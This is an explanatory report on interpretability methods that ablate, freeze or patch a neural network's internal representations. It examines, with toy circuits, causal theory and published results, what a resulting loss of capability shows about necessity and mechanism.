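# What it shows when freezing or ablating a learned representation destroys a capability

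## How researchers test whether a network needs one of its representations

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the network's weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers its parts produce while it processes an input), and try to match parts of the network to things it can do. To check a match, they often disable one part or hold it at a fixed value, then run the network again to see whether it has lost an ability. This report calls such an experiment a "collapse test", which is not an established term in the field.

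A capability here means above-chance performance on a defined task by a stated metric, such as the percentage of sums that a network gets right. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list verifying that a network lacks a capability among the tasks that most need methods that examine its internals, because tests of outward behaviour can only confirm that a capability is present. An engineer who wants to show that a dangerous capability is gone therefore has to know what a drop in the network's test score proves.

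### What a transformer passes from layer to layer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its layers then update these vectors one after another. The network uses the last token's final vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

The residual stream is the vector that runs up through the layers at each token position. If h is the stream that enters a layer, an attention block first adds its output, giving h′ = h + Attn(h), and an MLP block then adds its own, giving h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). (These equations leave out a rescaling step.) The stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vectors plus the sum of everything that earlier blocks have added. Barez and colleagues credit this picture of a shared channel to Elhage, Nanda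 and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. This additive structure suits experiments well because a researcher can change one term of the sum and run the rest of the network on the altered total.

An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions in the text, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result to the stream. Heads are the parts that move information between positions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back into the stream.

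*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the two kinds of block with an invented example that is much simpler than a real network. In the example, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of "Nobel" and "Peace" at that position and raises the logit for "Prize".

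A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, a neuron, a layer, or a direction in activation space. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the numbers in a vector, and several directions together span a subspace. Directions matter because a network can represent something across many neurons instead of in a single one.

### Information that is present and information that the network uses

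In the broadest sense, activations represent a variable when they carry information about it. If a layer's activity differs systematically between sentences about the past and sentences about the future, that layer represents tense. In *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from three further properties. The information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that later stages can process, and it may causally affect what those stages do. Information can have some of these properties without the others. The signals that leave the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain must process them further before a simple readout could recover it. A rat in a maze may have an internal state that records the texture of the walls in an easily readable format but has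 no effect on where the rat goes.

In this report, a "representation" is any pattern of internal activity that carries information about some variable. Researchers need experiments to determine whether the network uses that information, because finding the pattern doesn't settle the question. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later part of the network uses.

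The standard tool for finding information in a network is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a variable from the network's activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs where the variable's value is known, save the activations at one layer, and fit the classifier (often logistic regression) to predict the value from them. If it predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a form such a classifier can read. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, used probes to compare the layers of small networks trained on parity, the task of tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even. In the recurrent networks, which process the string step by step, parity was hard to read in the early layers and almost perfectly readable in the last. This result shows where the information is, but the probe takes no part in the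 network's computation, and its accuracy would be the same if the network did not use that information.

### One test, step by step

Parity is also a convenient example for the collapse test because guessing gives 50% accuracy and the task requires only parity. Suppose a trained network answers 90% of test strings correctly, and a probe can decode parity from the output of one attention head. A researcher wants to know whether the network needs that head.

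She first records the clean score, 90%, with every component live, meaning that each computes its activity from the current input. She then runs the same strings through the same weights, but replaces the head's output each time with something else. Everything downstream of the head runs normally on the replacement. Accuracy falls to 60%.

On its face that is a fall of a third. But half of the original 90% was available by guessing, so the network had only 40 points of real capability to lose, and it has lost 30 of them. The retained fraction makes this correction:

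retained fraction = (ablated score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

If an intervention lowers a parity network's accuracy from 90% to 60%, and chance is 50%, the share of above-chance performance that remains is (60 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.25. A value of 1 means that the intervention left the score unchanged, and 0 means that the network does no better than guessing. Jiang instead reports the share lost, which here is 0.75. Some published measures don't subtract chance. The necessity score that Barez and colleagues propose is one minus the ratio of the ablated score to the clean score, which gives 0.33 for the raw accuracies in this example. Even if the network were reduced to guessing, its necessity score would be only 0.44, so readers comparing numbers across papers have to check which formula each one uses.

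*AI Mental Models* (2026) describes a small network with five internal states that contribute to its output through adjustable weights. After training, the experimenters removed one state at a time, rescaled the weights of the other four, and recomputed the output on held-out data without retraining. They measured performance as the correlation between the network's predictions and the data, where zero is chance level. The retained fractions below are calculated from the published correlations.

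| State removed | Test correlation | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8475 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.7331 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.7384 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.8474 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.2642 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.5519 | 0.65 |

The network performs as well without state 3 as with it, but loses more than two thirds of its performance without state 4. The other three states fall in between, and it is not obvious whether a network that retains 0.65 of its performance has lost the capability. The researchers also tested the network without retraining it, and a network trained without state 4 from the start might have found another way to do the task.

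Interventions differ in what the researcher substitutes for a component's activity. Ablation replaces the activity with something meant to carry none of its information, such as zeros, the component's average activity, or its activity on an unrelated input. Freezing holds the component at a fixed value while the rest of the network runs. The two overlap, since a component set to its average is also frozen, but a frozen value can still carry information. In one experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a network had to finish sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. The experimenters ablated the main heads for the task and then froze eight other heads at the outputs they had produced when the network was intact. Those outputs still reflected the sentence, but the heads could no longer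 respond to the damage elsewhere. Freezing them cut the network's margin on the task by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight randomly chosen heads, though the random figure varied widely (±0.37). If the main heads had not been ablated, freezing the eight heads at their intact values would have had no effect.

In machine learning, "freezing" also means holding weights fixed during training. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026), for instance, fixed the incoming weights of selected neurons while a robot's network learned a new behaviour. This limits what a network can learn, but the neurons still respond to every new input, so they are not frozen in the sense used here.

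### Copying activity between runs

Ablation is imprecise because a component's activity usually carries several kinds of information at once. While a network processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating them could damage the answer by removing any of this information. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another, lets the researcher choose what to change. In the procedure Heimersheim and Nanda describe, the researcher runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing a chosen component's activations with those saved from the Louvre run. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the component carries information that distinguishes the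 two landmarks and that later parts of the network use. The language and sentence form are the same in both runs, so they don't explain the change in the logits.

A researcher can copy activity from a corrupted input into a clean run and see what breaks the answer, or copy activity from the clean input into a corrupted run and see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda take breakage as evidence that the patched activity was necessary to maintain the behaviour, and recovery as evidence that it was sufficient to restore the behaviour, but they warn that neither result implies the other.

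### From a lost capability to a claim about the network

In an appendix on causal reasoning, Barez and colleagues give the textbook form of the inference that researchers draw from a collapse test: a component S is necessary for a behaviour B if removing S makes B disappear. Jiang describes how researchers commonly apply this inference to a direction found by a probe. They infer that the network relies on the direction if removing it greatly reduces task accuracy, and that the network can do without it if accuracy hardly changes.

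A representation can support a capability without being necessary for it. It supports the capability if changing or restoring it changes or restores performance in at least some conditions, which patching experiments often show. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an arrangement, which they liken to an OR gate, where either of two components can supply what the output needs. Restoring either component in a corrupted run brings the answer back, but knocking out just one in a clean run changes nothing because the other is still there. A researcher who knocks out one component and sees no drop in performance would therefore be wrong to conclude that it had no role.

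Showing that a representation is necessary also leaves open whether it is the mechanism, meaning the parts and steps by which the network computes the answer, or only a condition that lets the network run. In the Nobel example, corrupting any one of the token vector for "Peace", the copying head or the neuron destroys the answer. All three are necessary, but they do different things, and knowing that they are necessary does not show what each one does.

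Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ablated five attention heads in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts that ask for addition and subtraction of clock times. The ablation lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which corresponds to a probability about 15% as large as before. On other families of prompts, it lowered the log-probability by at most 0.486 nats. Quirke could read information about the task from the heads' activity, and restoring the clean activity of the leading head at the prompt positions repaired most of the damage. But copying that head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt did not shift the answer towards addition any more than in a control where both prompts called for the same operation. Quirke concludes that the copied activity carried broad context from the prompt,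 not the operation of adding times.

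## Supporting a capability, being necessary for it, and being its mechanism

Quirke's clock-time experiment suggests that supporting a capability, being necessary for it and being its mechanism are separate claims. Exact definitions make the differences easier to see, and three circuits small enough to check by hand show how they arise.

### Three definitions

*Probabilities of causation* (Pearl, 1999) describes a system as a set of equations, one for each variable. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Freezing a component does the same to a network. Let S be the component, y the right answer and out the network's answer, so that P(out = y) is the network's accuracy on the task.

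S supports the capability if, for some value s and some condition c,

P(out = y | do(S = s), c) ≠ P(out = y | c)

The condition c can be a type of input, or a run in which the researcher has already corrupted other activity. This requirement is weak because one value and one condition are enough to meet it.

S is necessary for the capability, relative to a replacement value s₀ chosen to carry none of S's information, if accuracy is above chance when S is live and

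P(out = y | do(S = s₀)) = chance

Measured scores rarely equal chance exactly, so researchers need a threshold. A component that is necessary in this sense also supports the capability, since replacing it with s₀ changes the accuracy.

The claim that S is the mechanism, or part of it, has no formula of this kind because it concerns the equations themselves: what S takes as input, what function it computes, and how later parts use the result. A collapse test deletes the equation for S, so the ablated score is the same whatever S computed before. Suppose two networks differ only in the steps they use to compute S, and S takes the same values in both on every test input. Their clean scores will be equal, and so will their ablated scores, so comparing scores can't reveal which steps either network uses.

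### Three circuits

In each of these circuits, the right answer y is 0 or 1 equally often, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. All three circuits are right on every input when intact. The last three columns give the accuracy after a researcher replaces one component with 0, with 1, or with its value on another input picked at random.

| Circuit | Component replaced | With 0 | With 1 | With its value on a random input |
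|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) OR circuit: out = A OR B, where A = B = y | A | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| (b) Single wire: out = A, where A = y | A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| (c) Gate circuit: out = y AND G, where G is always 1 | G | 50% | 100% | 100% |

In the OR circuit, setting A to 1 on an input where y = 0 flips the output from 0 to 1, so A supports the capability. But zeroing A doesn't change the output, because B still carries y. So A is not necessary relative to zero, even though it is as much a part of how the circuit works as B is.

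Zeroing G in the gate circuit makes the output 0 on every input, and accuracy falls to 50%. G is therefore necessary relative to a baseline of zero. It lets the circuit run, but it has the same value on every input, so it carries no information about y and can't distinguish a 1 from a 0.

The table also shows why the definition of necessity has to specify a replacement. The constants 0 and 1 both contain no information about y, but freezing A at 1 in the OR circuit would cause a complete collapse, because an OR gate outputs 1 whenever any input is 1. Only the single wire falls to chance under all three replacements.

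### Necessity on one input, on a whole task, and for any network

The definition above averages over a task, but a researcher may want to know whether the network needed S for one particular input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as y_{S←0}(x₀) ≠ y(x₀), meaning that ablating S changes the output on input x₀. In the single-wire circuit, zeroing A makes the output 0 for every input. This changes the output when y = 1 but not when y = 0, so the circuit is still right half the time.

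Pearl's probability of necessity (PN) connects the two levels. It is the probability that an effect would have been absent without its cause, given that both occurred. Here the cause is that S is live and the effect is that the answer is right. The parity network got 90 of 100 strings right with the head live and 60 right with it replaced. Replacing the head turned 30 right answers wrong if it corrected none of the 10 original errors, and 40 if it corrected all of them. PN therefore lies between 30/90 and 40/90, the same bounds that Pearl's general formula gives.

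If an intervention never corrects a wrong answer, PN equals its lower limit, (0.90 − 0.60)/0.90 = 0.33. The necessity score that Barez and colleagues propose has the same value, so under that assumption their score is the share of right answers that the ablation makes wrong.

An average can even hide dependence entirely. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) describes a game in which a player wins a dollar for guessing a fair coin toss correctly and loses a dollar for guessing wrong. Choosing heads or tails makes no difference to the average result, but a player who has just won knows that the other choice would have lost.

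Joshi and colleagues argue that necessity on a single input is a counterfactual claim, which requires a model of what stays fixed when S changes, and that average effects of interventions don't establish it. This is a severe obstacle in medicine, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. It is a smaller obstacle for neural networks because, as Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, researchers have complete control over the computation. They can run the same input through the same weights twice, changing only S, and compare the answers. For a named component and a stated replacement, they can therefore calculate necessity on that input directly, but the result doesn't extend to inputs they haven't tried.

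A component that is necessary in one network may also not be necessary in another. The OR circuit and the single wire solve the same task, but A is necessary in only one of them. The task requires the output to vary with y, but doesn't require any particular component to carry y. A collapse test on one trained network is evidence about that network's weights, and a second training run might produce a different arrangement.

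### How philosophers and statisticians divide up causes

The same difficulties arise in ordinary talk about causes. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts trace to a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for the fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Mackie proposes that the short-circuit was an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that was itself unnecessary but sufficient, or an "INUS condition" for short.

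Formally, A is an INUS condition of a result P if P occurs exactly when (A and X) or Z occurs, and neither A nor X is sufficient alone. (Z is Mackie's Y, renamed to avoid confusion with the right answer y.) X stands for the other things A needs, such as the flammable material, and Z for all the other ways to get the result. Mackie also allows for cases where X, Z or both are missing, and these match the three circuits. "A or Z" describes the OR circuit, with B as Z. "A" alone describes the single wire. "A and X" describes the gate circuit, with G as A and the signal y as X. The full form, "(A and X) or Z", describes an attention head that has an effect only with the help of other parts, in a network with another route to the same answer.

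According to Mackie, someone who says that A caused P often implies that A belongs to such a formula, that A was present, that X was present, and that every alternative in Z that doesn't involve A was absent. The last condition matters most for a collapse test. Changing A and seeing the output change can show that A and X have an effect, but showing that the alternatives were absent requires separate evidence.

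If several sufficient conditions are present at once, Mackie counts a factor as necessary on that occasion only if it belongs to every one of them. His example is a cricket team whose wicket-keeper, also a good batsman, gets injured. He can't bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either failure would have lost the match on its own, so neither was necessary for the defeat, but the injury that caused both was. Similarly, zeroing A or B alone does not harm the OR circuit's performance, but cutting off the signal that feeds both reduces it to chance.

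Pearl turns necessity and sufficiency into probabilities. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the mirror image of PN: among cases where cause and effect are both absent, it is the probability that introducing the cause would produce the effect. The probability that the effect responds both ways, PNS, combines them. With x and y′ standing for the presence of the cause and the absence of the effect, and so on,

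PNS = P(x, y) · PN + P(x′, y′) · PS

In general, none of these three properties determines the others. In the table below, the cause is that the component equals 1, and the effect is that the circuit outputs 1.

| Component | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|
| A in the OR circuit | 0 | 1 |
| A in the single wire | 1 | 1 |
| G in the gate circuit | 1 | undefined, as G is never 0 |
| The signal y in the gate circuit | 1 | 1 |

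Pearl writes that the probability of necessity (PN) "emphasizes the absence of alternative processes", while the probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns whether an active process can produce the effect. In the OR circuit, A can produce the output, so its PS is 1, but its duplicate can produce the output too, so A's PN is 0.

### From support to necessity

A researcher who finds that changing S changes the answer, and concludes that the network can't do without S, relies on two further premises:

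- **No other route.** Nothing else in the network can supply the answer when S is gone.
- **Clean removal.** The intervention takes away everything S contributed and does nothing else.

The OR circuit violates the premise that there is no other route, because B supplies the answer. Freezing A at 1 instead of 0 also violates the premise that the removal is clean, because it removes a true signal and adds a false one. The single wire and the gate circuit satisfy both premises when the researcher zeroes the component.

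The two premises are hard to separate. One could describe A and B as two representations of y, which gives the circuit two routes, or as a single representation spread over two places, in which case zeroing A removes only half of it. The accuracy is 100% under either description. So when a capability survives an ablation, a researcher cannot tell from that result alone whether to look for a backup elsewhere or to remove more of the representation she was already studying.

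The OR circuit is an example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes that are each sufficient. Mueller borrows a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time suggests that neither broke it. In Mueller's neural version, two neurons each push a third nearly to its maximum, so the two together activate it little more than either does alone. Ablating either one has almost no effect, and a search that examines components one at a time discards both.

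A researcher's choice of inputs can create or remove this problem. Mueller imagines one component that detects geographical terms, another that detects political terms, and a third that predicts the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions, the two detectors may be active together and look redundant, but more varied questions would activate one without the other.

In preemption, a related arrangement, one cause keeps another from acting. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, Billy's doesn't break the bottle, though it would have if she had missed. A circuit with this structure is out = A OR B, where A = y and B = y AND NOT A. B is inactive while A works, and takes over when a researcher zeroes A. Mueller classes the backup attention heads found in language models as preemption, and suggests that ablation would reveal the main component, but would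 reveal the backup only once the main component was gone. In this circuit, however, ablating A doesn't reveal even A, because B compensates fully and the output doesn't change. Ablation reveals the main component only if the backup compensates partially, as is often the case with self-repair in real models.

It is less certain how often simultaneous overdetermination occurs. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, and that when several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, so each component's effect can be detected on its own. That makes the OR circuit an extreme case. But Mueller argues that overlooking redundant components would be a systematic error, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

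Testing components in combination would catch such cases. Zeroing A and B together in the OR circuit brings accuracy to 50%, so the pair is necessary although neither member is. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and 100 components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Mueller therefore suggests searches that add one component at a time to a set. He also recommends injecting high activity into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. In the OR circuit, injection would show that A supports the capability. Injection therefore helps researchers find components that single ablations miss, but it doesn't show that any of them is necessary.

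Mueller describes another way a collapse test can miss part of a mechanism. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component in a network can shape an intermediate representation even though removing the component doesn't change the final answer.

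Mueller found something similar in Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier study had traced how the model continues numbered lists, and its circuit included a learned direction in the fourth layer that promotes the next item in a sequence. The circuit had no connections leading into that direction, because the method kept only components with a large enough effect on the final answer. Mueller ran the method again with the direction's activity as the outcome and found earlier directions that respond to particular numbers, then to sequences of numbers in any order, and then to increasing sequences.

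### From collapse to mechanism

The inference from a collapse to a mechanism relies on different premises. The researcher has already seen that ablating S destroys the capability. To conclude that S is part of how the network computes the answer, she must also assume:

- **Specific damage.** The loss comes from removing S in particular, and a comparable disturbance elsewhere would not have caused it.
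- **Use of content.** The network uses what S contains, meaning how S varies with the input, and does not merely need S to be present.

The gate circuit violates the content premise. Whether it also violates the specificity premise depends on what else G controls. If G also gated an unrelated task, zeroing it would destroy both, and a researcher who measured the second task would notice that the damage was general. If G gates only this task, zeroing it leaves every other capability intact, so the damage is perfectly specific even though G is not part of the computation of y. Evidence of specificity is therefore valuable, but it does not replace evidence about content.

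Both premises hold for the single wire, so the test correctly shows that the answer passes through A and that the circuit uses A's content. But it doesn't show how A came to equal y. If y were the parity of a string, the circuit would do all its parity tracking before A, in an equation that the intervention deleted.

Fire is a familiar version of the gate circuit, with oxygen as G and a struck match as the signal. Pearl's 2019 paper models a fire that occurs only if both are present. Both are necessary, so PN is 1 for each, yet most people would name the match as the cause. One reason is that the match has a higher PS. Striking a match where there is no fire would very probably start one, because oxygen is nearly always present, while adding oxygen to a room without it would very probably do nothing, because lit matches are rare.

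A high PS does not identify the mechanism, because PS depends on how common each factor is. Fire needs both oxygen and a struck match, and the two play the same role in that rule. Pearl notes that a chemist might call oxygen the cause rather than the match, since fire is a process of oxidation in which oxygen is an active agent and the match only raises the temperature. His paper also varies how often the factors occur while the rule stays the same. If separate fair coins decide whether oxygen is present and whether someone strikes a match, PS is one third for both. If the two always occur together, PS is zero for both, because whenever there is no fire both are missing and adding one is never enough.

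Mackie's notion of a causal field describes what people do when they pick the match as the cause. The question "What causes influenza?" can mean why some people in the whole population catch it and others don't, or why some people exposed to the virus catch it and others don't. In the second case, exposure is part of the background and can't be the answer, because everyone being compared was exposed. Similarly, a researcher who asks why the gate circuit outputs 1 on some inputs and 0 on others is treating G as background, because G is 1 in every case. A collapse test answers a different question because it sets G to a value it never takes in normal operation.

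Researchers seldom write such premises down. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) list assumptions that common methods require. Two correspond closely to the premises for necessity: "pathway exclusivity", meaning that patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and "intervention completeness", meaning that ablation removes all the target information. A third, that the change in behaviour reflects the content under test, resembles the content premise. Lin and Liu stress that a measured effect shows what happened during an intervention, and that a causal conclusion also needs reasons to think these assumptions hold.

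Their evidence about current practice is limited. In ten papers they selected, a single coder found no section devoted to such assumptions, but judged that six papers discussed them in part. They also report that none of the 30 papers in a larger audit had such a section, but its two coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as title and year. An abstract can't show whether the body of a paper has such a section, so the larger audit adds little.

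In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared what each experiment could establish with what the accompanying text claimed. They found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported, though this figure depends on how the team interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use loosely by convention. In a case study on patching, they argue that calling a set of components "the mechanism" implies that the set is necessary and that it is the only one capable of producing the behaviour, and that neither follows from finding that changing the set shifts the output on average.

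### Whether noising and denoising together close the gap

Patching in both directions can reveal components that a single test would miss. Heimersheim and Nanda call the necessity test, which copies corrupted activity into a clean run, "noising", and the sufficiency test, which does the reverse, "denoising". In their account, if either of two components is enough to produce an output (an OR gate), only denoising detects them one at a time. If the output needs both components, only noising does, because noising either one breaks the output but denoising either one fails to restore it. Joshi and colleagues endorse combining the tests as one practical step towards showing necessity.

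Applying both tests to the three circuits shows what they add. The clean and corrupted runs here have opposite right answers.

| Component | Clean y = 1, corrupted y = 0 | Clean y = 0, corrupted y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A in the OR circuit | Noising has no effect; denoising restores the answer | Noising breaks the answer; denoising has no effect |
| A in the single wire | Noising breaks the answer; denoising restores it | Noising breaks the answer; denoising restores it |
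| G in the gate circuit | Neither has any effect | Neither has any effect |

The pair handles the content premise well. G has the same value in both runs, so copying it changes nothing, and a researcher would not mistake it for the part that distinguishes 1 from 0. But for the same reason, patching can't show that the circuit needs G. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about prompts that ask which country Angela Merkel or Joe Biden leads. Patching between these prompts reveals components that respond to the difference between the two people, but misses any that register only that the answer should be a country.

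In the OR circuit, whether A looks necessary or sufficient depends on which run the researcher calls clean. A looks sufficient but not necessary for the answer 1, and necessary but not sufficient for the answer 0, because an OR gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0. Neither description holds for the whole task, so a researcher has to run both tests in both directions before drawing a conclusion about A.

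The pair of tests fails more completely under preemption. In the circuit where B = y AND NOT A, B is 0 in the clean run (y = 1) because A is active, and 0 in the corrupted run because y = 0, so copying B between the runs changes nothing. The tests on A would show that something else can supply the answer, but the tests on B would not indicate that it is B. Mueller's suggestion of injecting high activity would reveal B's role, because setting B to 1 when y = 0 flips the output, and B is never 1 in either of the original runs.

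Passing both tests also does not show what the mechanism is. In Heimersheim and Nanda's invented "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, restoring the neuron in the second layer is enough to bring back the answer, because that neuron's clean activity already reflects everything the earlier parts did. The copying head before it is essential, but restoring it alone does not bring the answer back. The extreme case is the last token's final vector, from which a transformer computes its scores for the next token. Replacing the whole vector with one from a corrupted run always breaks the answer, and restoring it always repairs it. These results would be the same whether the network tracked parity one digit at a time or had memorised the answer to every string.

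## What freezing and ablation put in place of the representation

A researcher can't just remove a component from a running network, because later parts still need a number in place of its output. She has to substitute other activity, and the result depends on what she chooses, as it did for G in the gate circuit and as it does in published tests on language models.

### Five common replacements

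Let S(x) be the activity of component S on input x. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives formulas for the five replacements below.

| Method | Replacement for S(x) | What it still carries | How it departs from normal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Nothing from S | S may never produce anything close to 0 |
| Mean ablation | The average of S(x′) over a reference set of inputs x′ | Whatever is constant across the reference set | The average may be a value that S never produces |
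| Resample ablation | S(x′) for an input x′ picked at random | The constant part, plus details of x′ | The value is normal for S but can contradict other components, which still reflect x |
| Counterfactual patching | S(π(x)), where π(x) is x with the task-relevant part changed | Everything that x and π(x) have in common | It contradicts other components only about the changed part |
| Optimal ablation | The constant a* that does the least harm | The constant part, as far as it helps with the task | a* may be a value that S never produces |

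The optimal constant is

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(x; S = a), M(x) ) ]

where M(x) is the intact network's output, M(x; S = a) is its output with S held at a, and L measures the difference between them. There is no direct formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

Suppose S is a head that helps a network complete the sentence about John, Mary and the bottle of milk, a task called indirect object identification. Resample ablation replaces S's activity with its activity on another sentence from the task. Counterfactual patching uses S's activity on the same sentence with three different names, which preserves the grammar but leaves no single right answer.

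Li and Janson call a method "total" if the replacement is independent of the current input. Counterfactual patching is only "partial", because π(x) shares most of its words with x. It therefore doesn't test necessity as defined here, which requires a replacement that carries none of S's information. If the capability survives the patch, the shared content may have preserved it. The patch can also insert a wrong answer as well as remove the right one. In the single wire, copying A from an input with the opposite answer makes every output wrong, so accuracy falls to 0% and the retained fraction is −1.

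In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) distinguish a hard intervention, which fixes a variable to a constant, from a soft one, which replaces the rule that computes it. Zero, mean and optimal ablation apply the same hard intervention to every input. Counterfactual patching amounts to a soft intervention across the task, because the new value still changes with the input. None of the five methods guarantees that the information is gone from the rest of the network. If a researcher makes the replacement after a head's output has been mixed with others, it will disable more than that head.

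### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a representation can lower performance. "Deletion" removes information about the input x that later parts of the network would have used. "Spoofing" adds false information, so the network treats x as a different input or receives a contradictory mixture of information that did not occur in training.

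In the OR circuit, zeroing A leaves accuracy at 100%, while replacing A with its value on a random input lowers accuracy to 75%. Both replacements remove all the information A carried about y, so the 25-point loss comes entirely from spoofing.

Li and Janson point out that almost any internal intervention creates activity outside the training distribution, which is a common objection to zero ablation in particular. The values of the other neurons in a layer nearly determine the value of any one neuron, so changing one and leaving the rest alone produces a combination that the network would practically never produce by itself. Such a combination does no harm if later parts respond to the new value as they would have responded to the old one. Activity that looks normal can still lead to a wrong output if it belongs to a different input. The rarity of a replacement is therefore only a rough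 guide to what matters, which is how later parts respond to it.

### Presence and variation

A component's activity can be split into its average over a reference set and its deviation from that average on each input:

S(x) = μ + δ(x)

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to compare methods. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes δ(x) and keeps μ. The difference between the two ablated scores is therefore the effect of removing μ once δ(x) is gone.

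Freezing a component at its usual value also keeps the constant. If a capability is lost when S is zeroed but remains when S is frozen, the capability depends on S being present but not on S varying. The simplest case is G in the gate circuit, where μ = 1 and δ(x) = 0 on every input. Mean, resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation all leave G at 1 and accuracy at 100%, so only zero ablation shows that the circuit needs G.

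Components in real networks usually vary at least a little, as in this example. An output neuron returns 1 if its total input is above 5, and 0 otherwise. A signal contributes 2 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 0. Component S contributes 3.5 or 4.5, depending on sentence length, which is unrelated to y.

| | Total when y = 1 | Total when y = 0 | Accuracy | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S live | 5.5 or 6.5 | 3.5 or 4.5 | 100% | 1 |
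| S set to 0 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| S set to its mean, 4 | 6 | 4 | 100% | 1 |

A researcher would call S necessary after zeroing it but dispensable after replacing it with its mean, even though both accuracy measurements are correct. The network needs about 4 units of input from S to bring the neuron close to its threshold, but it doesn't use the variation in that input.

Mean ablation keeps a representation present only if later parts of the network treat its mean as a normal value. Suppose S is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, regardless of y, and a later neuron passes on y only when S² is above 0.5. The mean is 0, so mean ablation shuts the neuron off and accuracy falls to 50%. Resample ablation leaves accuracy at 100%, because the resampled S is still always +1 or −1. Accuracy can therefore collapse under mean ablation because the network needed S to vary or only because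 the mean was abnormal, and resampling helps to distinguish these causes.

If μ is close to zero, zero and mean ablation insert almost the same values, so their results should agree. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports this prediction. The researchers ablated the top 1% of units for each of several grammatical phenomena using both methods and compared the damage. In five language models with average activations near zero, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where averages often differed significantly from zero, it was 0.541. Many well-known ablation studies used GPT-2, so they may exaggerate how much the choice between zero and mean matters in other models.

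### What optimal ablation changes

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation to measure the effect of deletion alone. They ask how well the network could have performed without S, and argue that a replacement which does worse than another must have added harm of its own. They also prove that no total ablation can do better than the best constant, which optimal ablation uses. A random replacement's average loss is an average over the losses of different constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. So if removing a component does most of the damage under optimal ablation, removing it will do at least as much damage under zero, mean or resample ablation when the same loss function is used throughout, but large damage under those methods doesn't imply large damage under optimal ablation.

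The differences were large in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Li and Janson ablated its attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time on the indirect object task. The last column below compares each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual patching, which they consider the best earlier method when a suitable π(x) exists.

| Method | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
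|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, a better constant would have avoided almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing. Li and Janson attribute all such excess damage to spoofing. But by that standard, the collapse from zeroing G in the gate circuit would also be spoofing, because fixing G at its optimal constant, 1, does no damage. A researcher who wants to know whether the network needs G to be present would count that collapse as a real dependence. Optimal ablation is better suited to testing whether a component has to vary than whether it has to be present.

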